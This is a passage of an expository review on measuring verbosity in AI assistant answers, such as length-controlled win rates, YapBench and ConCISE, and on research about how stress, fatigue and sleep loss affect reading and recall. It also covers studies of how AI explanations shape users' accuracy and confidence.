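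To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the same questions under different instructions and used GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times lost to the original. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But when they simply told GPT-4 to give more detail, its answers beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat the concise ones. This judge was evidently responding to more than length. Other judges may favor length more, since some clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test.

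However, a reply can gain information mass without becoming more useful. The advice on driver updates would raise the information mass of the reply about the frozen laptop, whether or not the user needed it. Judges that reward information mass can therefore still reward verbosity, as long as the extra material is new, relevant and correct.

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca as an alternative to length control. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares an assistant's answer with the reference from the same band. A 150-word answer is therefore compared with a reference of up to 200 words instead of the ordinary baseline, which averages 363 words.

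They also had people judge three kinds of GPT-4 answer, first against the ordinary baseline and then against the length-matched reference. The table compares these results with the LLM judge's length-controlled win rate.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
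| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues see the large gaps between the first two columns as a failure of length control. That seems unfair, because a length-controlled win rate isn't meant to predict votes on answers of different lengths. The last column is a better standard, since it also describes answers of equal length, and the gaps there are about 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17.

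The 10-point gap in the last row is still a problem for length control. The length-controlled estimate showed no improvement from telling GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical. But people preferred those answers to references of similar length 59 percent of the time. The regression probably attributed some real improvement to length, because the better answers were also longer.

The first column also shows that people chose the concise answers even less often than the LLM judge did (10.8 percent versus 16.0 percent), so length bias may not be limited to machines. People may have missed information they wanted, or they may have shared raters' usual preference for answers that look thorough. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

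Length matching has its own weaknesses. Two answers in the same band can still differ greatly in length: one could have 210 words and the other 390. GPT-4 may also write worse when it has to meet a word count, which would make the assistant being tested look better by comparison. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length can change its meaning or quality.

They used the method to check how much of DPO's apparent benefit depends on length, comparing three sizes of Tülu 2, an open family of models, before and after DPO.

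| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain in win rate, ordinary baseline | Gain in win rate, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 204 to 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 193 to 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 to 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

DPO made the answers about 40 to 45 percent longer. When the references were of similar length, the gain shrank by between a sixth and a third. So preference training did improve these models, but the ordinary test overstated the improvement.

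### What equal-length comparisons leave out

All of these corrections assume that the developer wants to compare two models at the same length. That is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but when it is useful detail, the correction hides part of the difference in quality. The regression estimates only how verdicts change with length on average, so it can't distinguish padding from sentences the user needed.

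A length-controlled win rate can also describe answers that the assistant never wrote. If an assistant always answers the laptop question in 20 words and the baseline uses 300, the win rate is a prediction of how the assistant's 300-word answer would compare. That prediction is fairly safe if some of the assistant's answers are close to the baseline's in length. If they are all far shorter, the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the length term, as the truncation trick showed.

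Comparing answers of equal length doesn't show whether both are too long. If two assistants each take 300 words to explain how to restart a laptop when 20 would be enough, controlling for length changes nothing. One answer will win, but either would give the user 280 unnecessary words to read. Length control removes the advantage of writing more without penalizing unnecessary length, so a model with an excellent length-controlled win rate can still be very verbose.

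These methods also don't measure reading effort or comprehension. A voter on Arena or an LLM judge chooses between answers, but nobody checks whether a user could find the instruction, understood it, or remembered it afterward. Checking that requires studies of readers. Developers can measure excess length without recruiting readers, as long as someone has decided what a sufficient answer looks like.

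### Measuring excess length with YapBench

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a test of 304 English prompts that call for very short answers. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer they still considered correct, clear and sufficient. They revised or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing.

The prompts are of three kinds. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty, such as "help", "42" or a row of dots, and need only a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*. The remaining 118 call for one line of code or one command.

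The score for each answer is its excess length in characters:

YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the sufficient answer)

The sufficient answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", one character. An answer of 147 characters that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities has a YapScore of 146. Formatting symbols do not count. Neither does reasoning that the service reports separately from the final answer, because the user doesn't have to read it. An answer shorter than the sufficient one scores zero, so a model gains nothing by leaving out necessary words.

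The YapIndex is the average of a model's median scores on the three kinds of prompt. Using medians prevents a few very long answers from dominating the result, and averaging them gives each kind of prompt equal weight. The researchers tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with reasoning on and off. The table shows some of the scores, measured in excess characters.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
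|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest excess. GLM-4.5 had the highest, equivalent to about 240 unnecessary words in a typical answer, though its figure is uncertain by nearly 500 characters either way. The overall ranking hides large differences between kinds of prompt. GPT-5 was the briefest model on factual questions but answered unclear prompts with a short paragraph. GPT-4o was brief on both but added explanation before and after the command when a prompt needed only a single command.

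Individual answers show what the extra text contains. When sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash discussed a Douglas Adams novel, the metal molybdenum, rainbows, a baseball player and a character code before asking what the user wanted. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a history from Alexander Fleming's vacation to the Nobel Prize. Most of the added text in such examples is correct, but Grok 4.1 Fast, after correctly naming Mercury as the smallest planet, added that Pluto is larger in diameter, even though the figures in the same answer show that Pluto is only about half as wide as Mercury. YapBench counts the characters in that added sentence but does not account for the error.

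Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer models tended to have a slightly higher YapIndex, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend at all. Still, models do not seem to have become briefer on simple questions as they became more capable. These results cover models available at the end of 2025, so they exclude GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Arena added to its rankings in September 2026.

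A low YapIndex does not show that a model is good. Borisov and colleagues chose only prompts where brevity is ideal, and they did not check whether the answers were correct because they considered the prompts easy enough for any modern assistant. A model that answered every request in ten words would do very well on this test but would be useless for explaining a mortgage. The researchers plan to add requests that need detailed answers as a control.

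Even for these prompts, the right length is partly a matter of judgment. For "help", the sufficient answer is a question about what the user needs, but someone who can't easily describe the problem might do better with a few options to choose from. The researchers also sent single messages with no background instructions, so the results may differ from those in a finished product, where the developer can add instructions about length.

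### Measuring conciseness without a model answer

Writing a sufficient answer by hand is practical for 304 simple prompts but not for the millions of requests that users send. ConCISE, a metric Ghafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require a handwritten answer. As Borisov and colleagues describe it, language models compress the assistant's answer in three ways: rewriting it, extracting parts of it, and pruning words. An LLM judge checks that the meaning and names remain. The more the answer can shrink without losing either, the more redundant it was. The scores correlate with people's judgments of redundancy and verbosity on several tasks.

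ConCISE detects repetition better than it detects unnecessary information. The compressed version must preserve the content of the original answer, so if the 300-word reply about the frozen laptop shrinks to 180 words, it still has to include the advice on driver updates and backups. If 20 words would have been enough, 160 of those 180 are still excess. Borisov and colleagues raise this objection and add that the method requires several extra calls to a language model and that the results depend on which model does the compressing.

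For reasoning models, total output is a further source of confusion, because a model can use many tokens without giving the user much to read. One of YapBench's examples is an open model called Olmo 3.1 Think, which reasoned for several paragraphs about how to respond to the message "1" and then wrote two short sentences. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured efficiency for the whole output:

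correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × share finished × share of finished answers that are correct / average tokens

A model can do badly on this measure because it runs out of space before finishing, because its finished answers are wrong, or because it writes too much. On a set of logic puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy (76 and 75 percent), but Gemini used more than twice as many tokens. Kaiser and colleagues separated the three factors and found that Gemini's main weakness was frequently running out of space, though it was usually right when it finished.

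They also divided the number of tokens by the amount of work each puzzle required, based on its conditions and updates. Across 25 models, the result ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold difference. This figure is useful for estimating cost and waiting time, but it shouldn't be used to measure the burden on readers because it includes reasoning that users may never see.

### How much verbosity preference training explains

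The best evidence that preference training causes verbosity comes from comparing the same model before and after the training, as in the experiments with Tülu 2 and Nvidia's model. The Nvidia model's answers grew much longer with the English reward model but hardly changed with the multilingual one, so the effect depends on whose preferences the developer uses and how.

YapBench also shows that preference training doesn't force a model to give long answers to simple questions. The briefest model on its list, GPT-3.5-turbo, belongs to the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, for which OpenAI used preference training. Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences between models to choices made in the later stages of training. This is plausible, but they compared finished products, which differ in their data, example answers and intended style as well as in their preference training,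 so their results can't show how much each factor contributes.

Some verbosity may come from uncertainty. In work that Borisov and colleagues summarize, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. On some tasks GPT-4 did so about half the time. The wordy answers were less often correct and came with more statistical signs of uncertainty. A model uncertain about a date, for example, might give two dates and some background. But hard questions could separately cause both the errors and the extra words, so the correlation doesn't prove that uncertainty makes a model wordy.

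Uncertainty about facts probably doesn't explain long answers to most of YapBench's factual questions, such as who discovered penicillin, which a modern assistant can answer correctly. Uncertainty about what the user wants is a better explanation for long answers to the unclear prompts. In its reasoning about the message "1", DeepSeek V3.2 raises the option of asking for clarification, then chooses to give facts about the number one because its instruction is to be helpful. A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it gave an answer, but this example suggests how uncertainty and preference training could combine. If raters reward answers that cover several possible meanings, preference training may teach a model to respond to uncertainty with more text.

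Training a model to reason is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models arithmetic questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models with preference training often calculated anyway and sometimes introduced errors. But on YapBench, switching reasoning on did not consistently change how verbose the visible answer was. DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex fell from 426 to 215, Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800, and Claude Opus 4.5's stayed about the same.

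A developer with access to every stage of a model's training could settle much of this by running YapBench after each stage and recording the model's confidence on each question. If the excess length appears mainly after preference training and on questions where confidence is high, raters' preferences are the likely cause. If it appears earlier, correcting the reward model will not remove it. If it appears mainly where confidence is low, a length penalty might shorten the answers without making the model ask more often what the user meant.

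### Choosing a measure

These measures can give conflicting results for the same assistant. A correction might improve the assistant's length-controlled win rate without shortening its answers to simple questions, or it might reduce the assistant's YapIndex but also make it omit details from other answers. The table matches each measure to the question it suits.

| What the developer wants to know | Measure | Main limitation |
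|---|---|---|
| Which answers do evaluators choose as written? | Ordinary win rate | Favors longer answers if the evaluators do |
| Which model would win if the answers were equally long? | Length-controlled win rate | Can discount useful detail, and may describe answers nobody wrote |
| Do votes depend on length or on layout? | Style control | Can't separate style from quality that goes with it |
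| Does an answer beat another of similar length? | Length-matched comparison | The word limit may weaken the reference answer |
| How much longer than necessary are answers to simple requests? | YapScore and YapIndex | Ignores correctness and requests that need detail |
| How much repetition could be cut? | ConCISE | Keeps information that the user didn't need |
| Does a model waste tokens by failing to finish, by being wrong or by writing too much? | Kaiser and colleagues' efficiency measure | Includes reasoning that the user may not read |
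| Can a tired or hurried person find and understand the answer? | A test with readers | Slower and more expensive than scoring text |

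## How stress, fatigue and lack of sleep affect reading

An anxious or exhausted reader may have to work harder than others to get through the same long answer, or may understand less of it. Most of the evidence comes from students reading exam passages, volunteers who stayed awake all night, and patients listening to doctors. None of these people were reading answers from an AI assistant, and few of the studies varied how much people had to take in.

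### How anxious readers keep up their accuracy

Attentional control theory, which Michael Eysenck and colleagues set out in 2007, holds that anxiety draws attention toward threats and distractions. This leaves less capacity for the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. The harm to mental work grows as the task becomes more demanding.

The theory distinguishes effectiveness from efficiency. Effectiveness is how well a person does the task, usually measured by the share of correct answers. Efficiency compares that result with the effort or time it took. If two people each answer nine out of ten questions about a text correctly, one in two minutes and the other in three, they are equally effective but the slower reader is less efficient. Anxiety usually harms efficiency more than effectiveness, because people make up for the lost attention by trying harder.

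*How Do Stress Situations Affect Higher-Level Text Processing* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments by Manuel Calvo and colleagues in which anxious people went back over the text, slowed down or repeated the words to themselves. Going back was the most common. In a 1993 experiment, people with high test anxiety scored about as well as others but spent longer on each word, which a comprehension test alone would not have shown.

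Stress may therefore add more reading time to longer texts, since anxious readers may have to make the same extra effort for every sentence. As an invented example, suppose someone reads 240 words a minute when calm, and stress adds a fifth to their reading time. A 20-word instruction then takes six seconds instead of five, and a 300-word reply takes 90 seconds instead of 75. The extra time could grow faster than the length if the parts of the answer depend on one another, because the reader has to remember more and look further back. It could grow more slowly if the added text is padding the reader can recognize and skip. The theory is about demanding tasks, which are not always long.

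### Eye movements under stress

Xia and colleagues tested this kind of compensation with 43 students at a university in Singapore, 22 of them native speakers of English and 21 of Mandarin. Each student read six passages from a study book for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The passages averaged about 158 words, roughly half the length of the 300-word reply about the frozen laptop. Students could take as long as they liked, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

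The students read two passages under each of three conditions. Before the first two, the experimenter said the aim was to check the difficulty of the passages, not to rate the students. For the next two, the experimenter sat beside them taking notes, a camera filmed them, and they expected to be compared with an average score, which was falsely high. Before the last two, the experimenter told them they had failed to reach the average and needed to improve.

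Two measures of rereading rose under stress. The table gives average times in milliseconds, adjusted for sentence length.

| Measure | No stress | While being judged | After being told they had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading parts of a sentence before leaving it | 1,695 | 2,093 | 1,834 |
| Time from reaching a sentence to reaching the next one, including looks back | 8,680 | 10,286 | 10,059 |

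Xia and colleagues treat the measure in the top row as a sign of difficulty with grammar, and the one in the bottom row as a sign of difficulty connecting a sentence to what came before. Students took 16 to 18 percent longer to move on to the next sentence in the stressful conditions. They also reread more within sentences while the experimenter was judging them, but the smaller increase after the negative feedback could be due to chance. Both language groups showed these effects. Stress did not reliably change the total time students spent on a sentence at first reading, or the time they spent returning to it later.

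The researchers also conclude that stress made it harder to understand the passage as a whole, but only for second-language readers. The evidence for this is less consistent. These readers jumped between sentences less often while being judged than in the calm condition, then much more often after the negative feedback. In both stressful conditions, they spent a larger share of their rereading time on the sentence that stated the passage's conclusion, apparently looking for the main point. An answer that makes its main point easy to find might therefore help such readers even if it is no shorter, though the experiment didn't test this.

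Xia and colleagues had all the students complete the calm condition before the stressful one, to keep stress from carrying over. By the time the stress began, the students had therefore had more practice, which would tend to hide an effect of stress, and more time to get tired, which could be mistaken for one. The researchers did not measure how stressed the students felt. They also left each passage on the screen during the questions, so students could reread it before answering. The experiment shows extra effort, but it can't show whether that effort fully protected comprehension.

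### Picture stories with a time limit

Stress reduced comprehension of picture stories in an experiment by Varkentin, Brich and colleagues (2026), *Acute stress impairs visual narrative comprehension in younger but not older adults*. The participants were 203 younger adults, mostly students, with an average age of 23, and 212 adults aged 60 to 85. Some spent about six minutes on timed arithmetic and other puzzles while receiving feedback from the program that they were doing badly. The rest did easy tasks without time pressure. Everyone then saw 24 stories, each with a beginning, an end and a blank panel in between, and judged after each one whether a new picture showed the missing event.

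The younger adults were right 95 percent of the time without stress and 92 percent with it, so their errors rose from about five in 100 to eight. The older adults were right 84 percent of the time in both conditions. The effect of stress differed statistically significantly between the age groups (p = 0.029).

Younger participants had nine seconds to look at each story, and older ones had eleven. Unlike Xia and colleagues' readers, they could not take longer when they were struggling. Based on attentional control theory, we would expect errors when people have no time to compensate, but the researchers did not vary the time limit, so this explanation is untested.

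It is also unclear how resistant older people are to stress. Varkentin and colleagues suggest that experience helps them make sense of a story, but the older group started with easier puzzles and had more time for each response. After the puzzles, they rated their stress at 37 on a 100-point scale, the same as the younger group's rating before the puzzles. If they had been as stressed as the younger adults, they might have made more mistakes too.

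The stories contained no text. Filling in a missing event involves a kind of inference also used in reading, but it does not require finding one instruction among several paragraphs. The researchers wrote each story as text before an artist drew it, so they could repeat the experiment with the written versions.

Other evidence that stress impairs reading is indirect. The review *Advanced cancer patients’ understanding of prognostic information* cites a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which acute stress reduced working memory and cognitive flexibility. The effects were small on average but moderate in the studies with stronger methods. Reading depends on working memory, so some harm to comprehension is plausible. But stress doesn't impair every ability. Varkentin and colleagues cite research in which mild stress made people respond faster on two attention tests without making them less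 accurate.

### Fatigue and lack of sleep

Fatigue and lack of sleep are different, although people often have both. Hours of demanding work can mentally tire a well-rested person, and a break may be enough to restore them. Someone who has missed a night's sleep may need sleep to recover, even if they have done nothing difficult. Someone finishing a night shift may be both short of sleep and worn out by the work.

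Halin (2016), in *Distracted While Reading?*, offers some evidence that reading can cause fatigue. Fifty-six students read short texts and answered questions about them for about 45 minutes. On a nine-point scale, their average tiredness rose from 4.3 to 5.5, and their concentration fell from 6.1 to 4.1. The experiment doesn't show that people who are already tired understand less of what they read. A 300-word answer takes little more than a minute to read, so one long reply is unlikely to tire anyone this much, though a whole evening of them might.

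#### What sleep experiments measured

Research on sleep loss is more extensive, but much of it uses simpler material than an assistant's answer. *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people mostly had to remember words, letters, colors or pictures. In one study, 22 participants remembered short stories better after sleeping than after 12 hours without sleep. But experiments on long-term memory usually test how sleep after learning strengthens a memory, so they provide little evidence of how well a sleepy person understands a new text.

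Working-memory tests are closer to the demands of reading, but their results are mixed. People who had gone 24 to 57 hours without sleep were generally slower or less accurate at remembering letters for a short time. One study that used colors instead of letters found no difference after a night without sleep. In another, people short of sleep did as well as others early in the task but fell behind later. Kim and colleagues suggest that a burst of effort can briefly compensate for lost sleep. If the same is true of reading, a sleepy person might cope with a short answer but lose track of a long one. However, this inference comes from a laboratory memory task, and the decline may not begin until long after a reader would have finished 300 words.

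García, Del Angel and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, tested 12 students who stayed awake for 24 hours and 11 who slept normally. Lack of sleep reduced alertness and the ability to pick out a particular stimulus, keep responding steadily, and hold back a wrong response. Working memory did not decline significantly, but with only 12 sleep-deprived students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The declines it did find could make it harder to keep reading and to ignore irrelevant paragraphs, though the study did not test reading. García and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that more than 24 hours without sleep impairs verbal comprehension.

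Some researchers think that lack of sleep mainly weakens attention, so people can still handle challenging tasks but do badly on monotonous ones. Others think that simple tasks remain manageable and complex ones suffer. If monotony is the problem, padding in an assistant's answer would be especially bad for a sleepy reader, because it makes them search through easy text that doesn't matter. If complexity is the problem, an answer that compresses four conditions into one sentence could be worse than a longer one that explains them one at a time.

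#### Sleepiness and reading comprehension

Macchitella, Marinelli and colleagues (2020), in *Sleepiness, Neuropsychological Skills, and Scholastic Learning in Children*, gave 191 Italian schoolchildren, aged about 8 to 11, a questionnaire on daytime sleepiness and a series of standard tests, including one of reading comprehension. In that test, the children read a passage without a time limit and could look back at it while answering ten questions. Sleepier children tended to do worse in reading comprehension, spelling, mathematics and understanding spoken sentences, but not in tests of visual and spatial skill.

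Being able to look back evidently did not remove the difference. But the researchers did not control how much the children slept, so something else, such as illness or stress at home, may have affected both their sleepiness and their reading. The results may not apply to adults, who have much more practice at reading. How sleepy people feel is also an unreliable measure of how sleep loss affects them. Macchitella and colleagues cite an experiment in which less sleep made people sleepier and harmed their working memory, but the people who felt sleepiest were not the ones whose memory suffered most.

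### Noise and deadlines

Halin tested how students read with background noise, a mild form of divided attention. The students read paragraphs of about 130 words on invented animals, either in silence or with recorded conversation, aircraft noise or traffic noise in their headphones. Half saw the text in Times New Roman and half in Haettenschweiler, a dense typeface that is harder to read.

All three kinds of noise reduced the number of questions that students answered correctly when the text was in Times New Roman, but none did when it was in the harder typeface. When people were talking in the background, students with the harder typeface scored 11 percentage points higher than those with Times New Roman. In silence, the two groups' scores did not differ reliably. According to Halin, difficult text makes readers concentrate, so the noise distracts them less.

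This result suggests that making text easier may not always help a distracted reader, but it doesn't justify making answers hard to read. These students had agreed to read every paragraph and had 75 seconds for each one. A person looking for a way to restart a laptop might give up if the text is difficult. The students also only had to ignore the noise, whereas someone who reads an answer while talking to a customer or watching a child has to keep switching between two tasks.

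A deadline can keep someone from finishing a long reply even if it doesn't affect their ability to read. At 240 words a minute, someone with 30 seconds can read 120 words. Whether they reach the instruction in a 300-word reply depends on where it is and how well they skim. Anxious readers in Calvo's experiments compensated by rereading, which a deadline leaves less time to do. Halin gave readers generous time limits, so the results don't show how much people understand when they have to rush.

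### How much information patients remember

Research on medical advice bears more directly on length, because doctors often have to tell worried people several things at once. Meeusen and Porter (2015), in *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication*, cite figures from psychologist Philip Ley's 1966 article "What the patient doesn't remember". Of the patients who received two statements, 81.8 percent remembered everything, compared with 3.0 percent of those who received seven or more.

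The fall looks steeper than it is, because forgetting a single statement counts as a failure. If patients remember each statement with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(patient remembers all n statements) = p^n

For two statements, 81.8 percent corresponds to a p of about 0.90. If p stayed the same, about 50 percent of patients would remember all of seven statements. Only 3.0 percent did, which corresponds to a p of about 0.61. Patients who heard more therefore remembered a smaller share of it. That share fell by about a third, while the proportion of patients who remembered everything fell by 96 percent. Patients who need seven statements may also be more ill or more worried than those who need two, which could explain some of the difference.

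*What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* (Selic, Svab and colleagues, 2011) found no such decline immediately after a visit. Its 250 patients, from a Slovenian general practice, had each received one to four spoken instructions. Within a minute of leaving the doctor's office, every patient could repeat all of them. At a return visit, on average 47 days later, 32 percent had forgotten at least one. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the share of patients who remembered everything.

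| Instructions | Patients | Remembered everything at the return visit | Implied recall of each instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 130 | 83% | 91% |
| 3 | 80 | 48% | 78% |
| 4 | 21 | 29% | 73% |

These patients had a single health problem and no cognitive impairment, and the doctor finished each visit by asking whether everything was clear. Under those conditions, patients could take in four instructions, but these were harder to remember for several weeks. Selic and colleagues recommend giving no more than one or two at a time. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only one of the 19 patients with a single instruction forgot it. The doctor also gave as many instructions as the problem required, so patients with three or four may have had more complicated conditions.

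A better test would randomly assign people to receive more or less information. Selic and colleagues note that an earlier systematic review, by Watson and McKinstry, found no research on whether restricting the amount of information improves recall. *Effects of Physicians’ Information Giving on Patient Outcomes* (Lie, Juvet and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment that came closer to such a test. In that 2020 study, by Lehmann and colleagues, 253 people watched a video of a cancer consultation. Some saw a version with as much information as they preferred, and others saw the usual version. When asked open questions, the two groups recalled nearly the same share of the information, 55.9 and 54.9 percent. But the study tested the effect of matching people's preferences, and some people prefer more information while others prefer less, so it doesn't show whether a shorter explanation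 improves recall.

People given too much information may also cope by remembering what matters most. In *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, Kühne, Fauth and colleagues (2021) showed videos of a diagnosis to 136 people with cancer or a mental illness. The participants remembered important facts, such as the diagnosis, better than secondary ones, such as the name of the patient's family doctor. If this is typical, some extra detail may do little harm because people forget it. It would still take time to hear or read, and people can only prioritize the important facts if they can tell which ones they are.

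#### The effect of structure

Organizing information can improve recall even when nothing is cut. In a 2017 trial that Lie and colleagues review, Ackermann and colleagues had 234 students play patients leaving hospital. Some heard the information organized like a book, with a title, a table of contents and chapter headings before the details. They recalled an average of 9.7 out of 28 items, compared with 8.3 for students who heard it without this structure. The increase was 17 percent, but only about 1.4 items. Among the students with the least medical knowledge, recall rose by 42 percent.

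Announcing the structure takes extra words, so here added text can help. The students who knew least gained the most, which fits the earlier point about expertise. But Lehmann and colleagues tested a different form of structuring, spoken signposts such as "first" and "second", on 148 people and found no significant improvement.

Siegrist, Mata and colleagues (2021), in *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, tested the book method with 196 patients who had come to a Swiss emergency department with chest or abdominal pain. They trained some doctors to structure their explanations and others to show empathy. Patients whose doctors had learned to structure information recalled more of it immediately afterward, and over the next 30 days they reported following more of the doctor's recommendations.

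These patients had more reason to worry than Ackermann's students, so structure can evidently help in a stressful setting. The trial doesn't show whether it helps more there than elsewhere, because it did not include calm patients for comparison. It also doesn't show how structured explanations compare with doctors' usual ones, because both groups of doctors had special training.

#### Written and spoken information

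Selic's patients and the participants in the structuring trials listened to information instead of reading it. A listener must keep the speaker's pace and can't go back, whereas someone reading an assistant's answer can reread a line or return to it later. Forgetting is therefore less of a problem with written text, unless the reader has to put the screen away before acting. Finding the right line is more of a problem, but the recall studies didn't measure that. Their results apply more directly to voice assistants than to written answers.

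Written information seems to help people under strain. *Counselling about the Risk of Preterm Delivery*, a review of counseling for parents at risk of a premature birth, reports that anxiety reduced recall. Mothers who received printed information before or during the conversation remembered more than those who only heard it, but printed information given afterward made no difference to recall. In *Navigating Concurrent Diagnoses With Cancer and Mental Health Disorder*, a 2026 interview study, patients with anxiety or attention difficulties described large amounts of spoken information as overwhelming. One woman said of advice that nobody had written down, "I can't remember it when I feel under pressure."

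However, written information doesn't always help. Siegrist and colleagues point out that studies in emergency departments have had mixed results, possibly because the instructions are often too difficult for the patients. Anxious patients still have to read the sheet they are given, and how much a shorter one would help them is a separate question from whether writing is better than speech.

### Does length cost strained readers more?

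It would not be enough to show that long answers take more effort and that stressed people read less efficiently. The two effects might simply add up. To find out whether length is a greater burden under strain, an experiment has to measure an interaction:

interaction = (long − short, strained readers) − (long − short, rested readers)

Each term is a burden on the reader, such as the seconds a person needs to find an instruction. Suppose rested readers need 5 seconds with a short answer and 30 with a long one. If strained readers need 8 and 33 seconds, the long answer adds 25 seconds for both groups and there is no interaction. If strained readers need 8 and 50, the long answer adds 42 seconds for them, so the interaction is 17 seconds.

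None of the experiments described above varied both the length of a text and the state of its readers. Xia and colleagues varied stress but kept the passages nearly the same length. The patients in Selic's study received different numbers of instructions, but the researchers did not compare anxious patients with calm ones. It is plausible that verbosity is especially hard on people who are stressed, tired or short of sleep, but this research does not directly support that claim.

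Two of the experiments tested something similar. Varkentin and colleagues used picture stories at three levels of difficulty, with more characters and storylines at the higher levels. Stress did not reliably make the harder stories more of a problem for older adults, but it hadn't affected their overall accuracy either. For younger adults, the researchers analyzed difficulty without separating stressed from unstressed participants. Halin did find an interaction, but it was between typeface and noise, and the harder-to-read typeface protected readers from the noise.

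Theory doesn't settle the question either. Attentional control theory predicts that anxiety does more harm when a task is more demanding, while Halin's results suggest that a demanding text can help people ignore distractions. It is also unclear whether padding makes a text more demanding, because word count is a poor guide to cognitive load. So results from texts padded with easy sentences might not apply to long explanations of a difficult subject.

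A direct test would need many participants. If each combination of answer length and reader state has its own group, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. By that rule, a study like Varkentin's, with 203 younger adults, would need about 800. Testing each person on several answers would reduce the number, but participants might get tired or learn where to look.

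The researchers would also have to vary where the necessary instruction appears, because extra paragraphs after it may hardly hinder even an exhausted reader.

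## Measuring what longer AI answers cost their readers

Researchers have also studied people who read answers from AI assistants, in experiments and in records of real conversations. None of the studies below compared tired or stressed readers with rested ones, but they do show how a long answer can burden an ordinary reader, and how easily researchers can miss that burden when they rely on a convenient measure.

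### What to measure

There are at least seven ways to measure the burden a long reply puts on its reader. The table applies each one to the person with the frozen laptop.

| Measure | What a researcher would record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Seconds until the user stops reading | People who give up also stop reading |
| Comprehension | Whether the user can say which button to hold, and for how long | The user may have known already |
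| Recall | Whether the user still knows an hour later | Memory matters less if the reply stays on the screen |
| Error detection | Whether the user notices that the reply names the wrong button | A suspicious user rejects correct replies too |
| Decision quality | Whether the user restarts the laptop or pays for a needless repair | The result also depends on skill and luck |
| Self-reported effort | How hard the user says the reply was to follow | People may not notice or remember the effort |
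| Repeated questions | Whether the user asks the same thing again | People who give up ask nothing |

These measures need not agree, and reading time alone can't distinguish a careful reader from a struggling one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, with different kinds of help. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099). Among people who had only an AI explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so slower people tended to do worse, though each group had only 16 people.

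### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

It would be easier to ask people whether they liked the answer, which is roughly what preference training does. An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far liking an answer can differ from benefiting from it. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, and others added a paragraph of explanation. Half also had links to sources. The table covers the answers without links.

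| Average result | AI right, answer only | AI right, with explanation | AI wrong, answer only | AI wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who answered correctly | 67% | 78% | 22% | 17% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Participants with a follow-up question | 71% | 28% | 65% | 28% |
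| Minutes spent | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, which raised their accuracy when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong. The drop from 22 to 17 percent could be chance on its own, but the effect of an explanation clearly differed between right and wrong answers. The ratings don't show this difference. People rated justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, and explanations made them more confident in both cases, so a developer who collected only the ratings would conclude that explanations always help.

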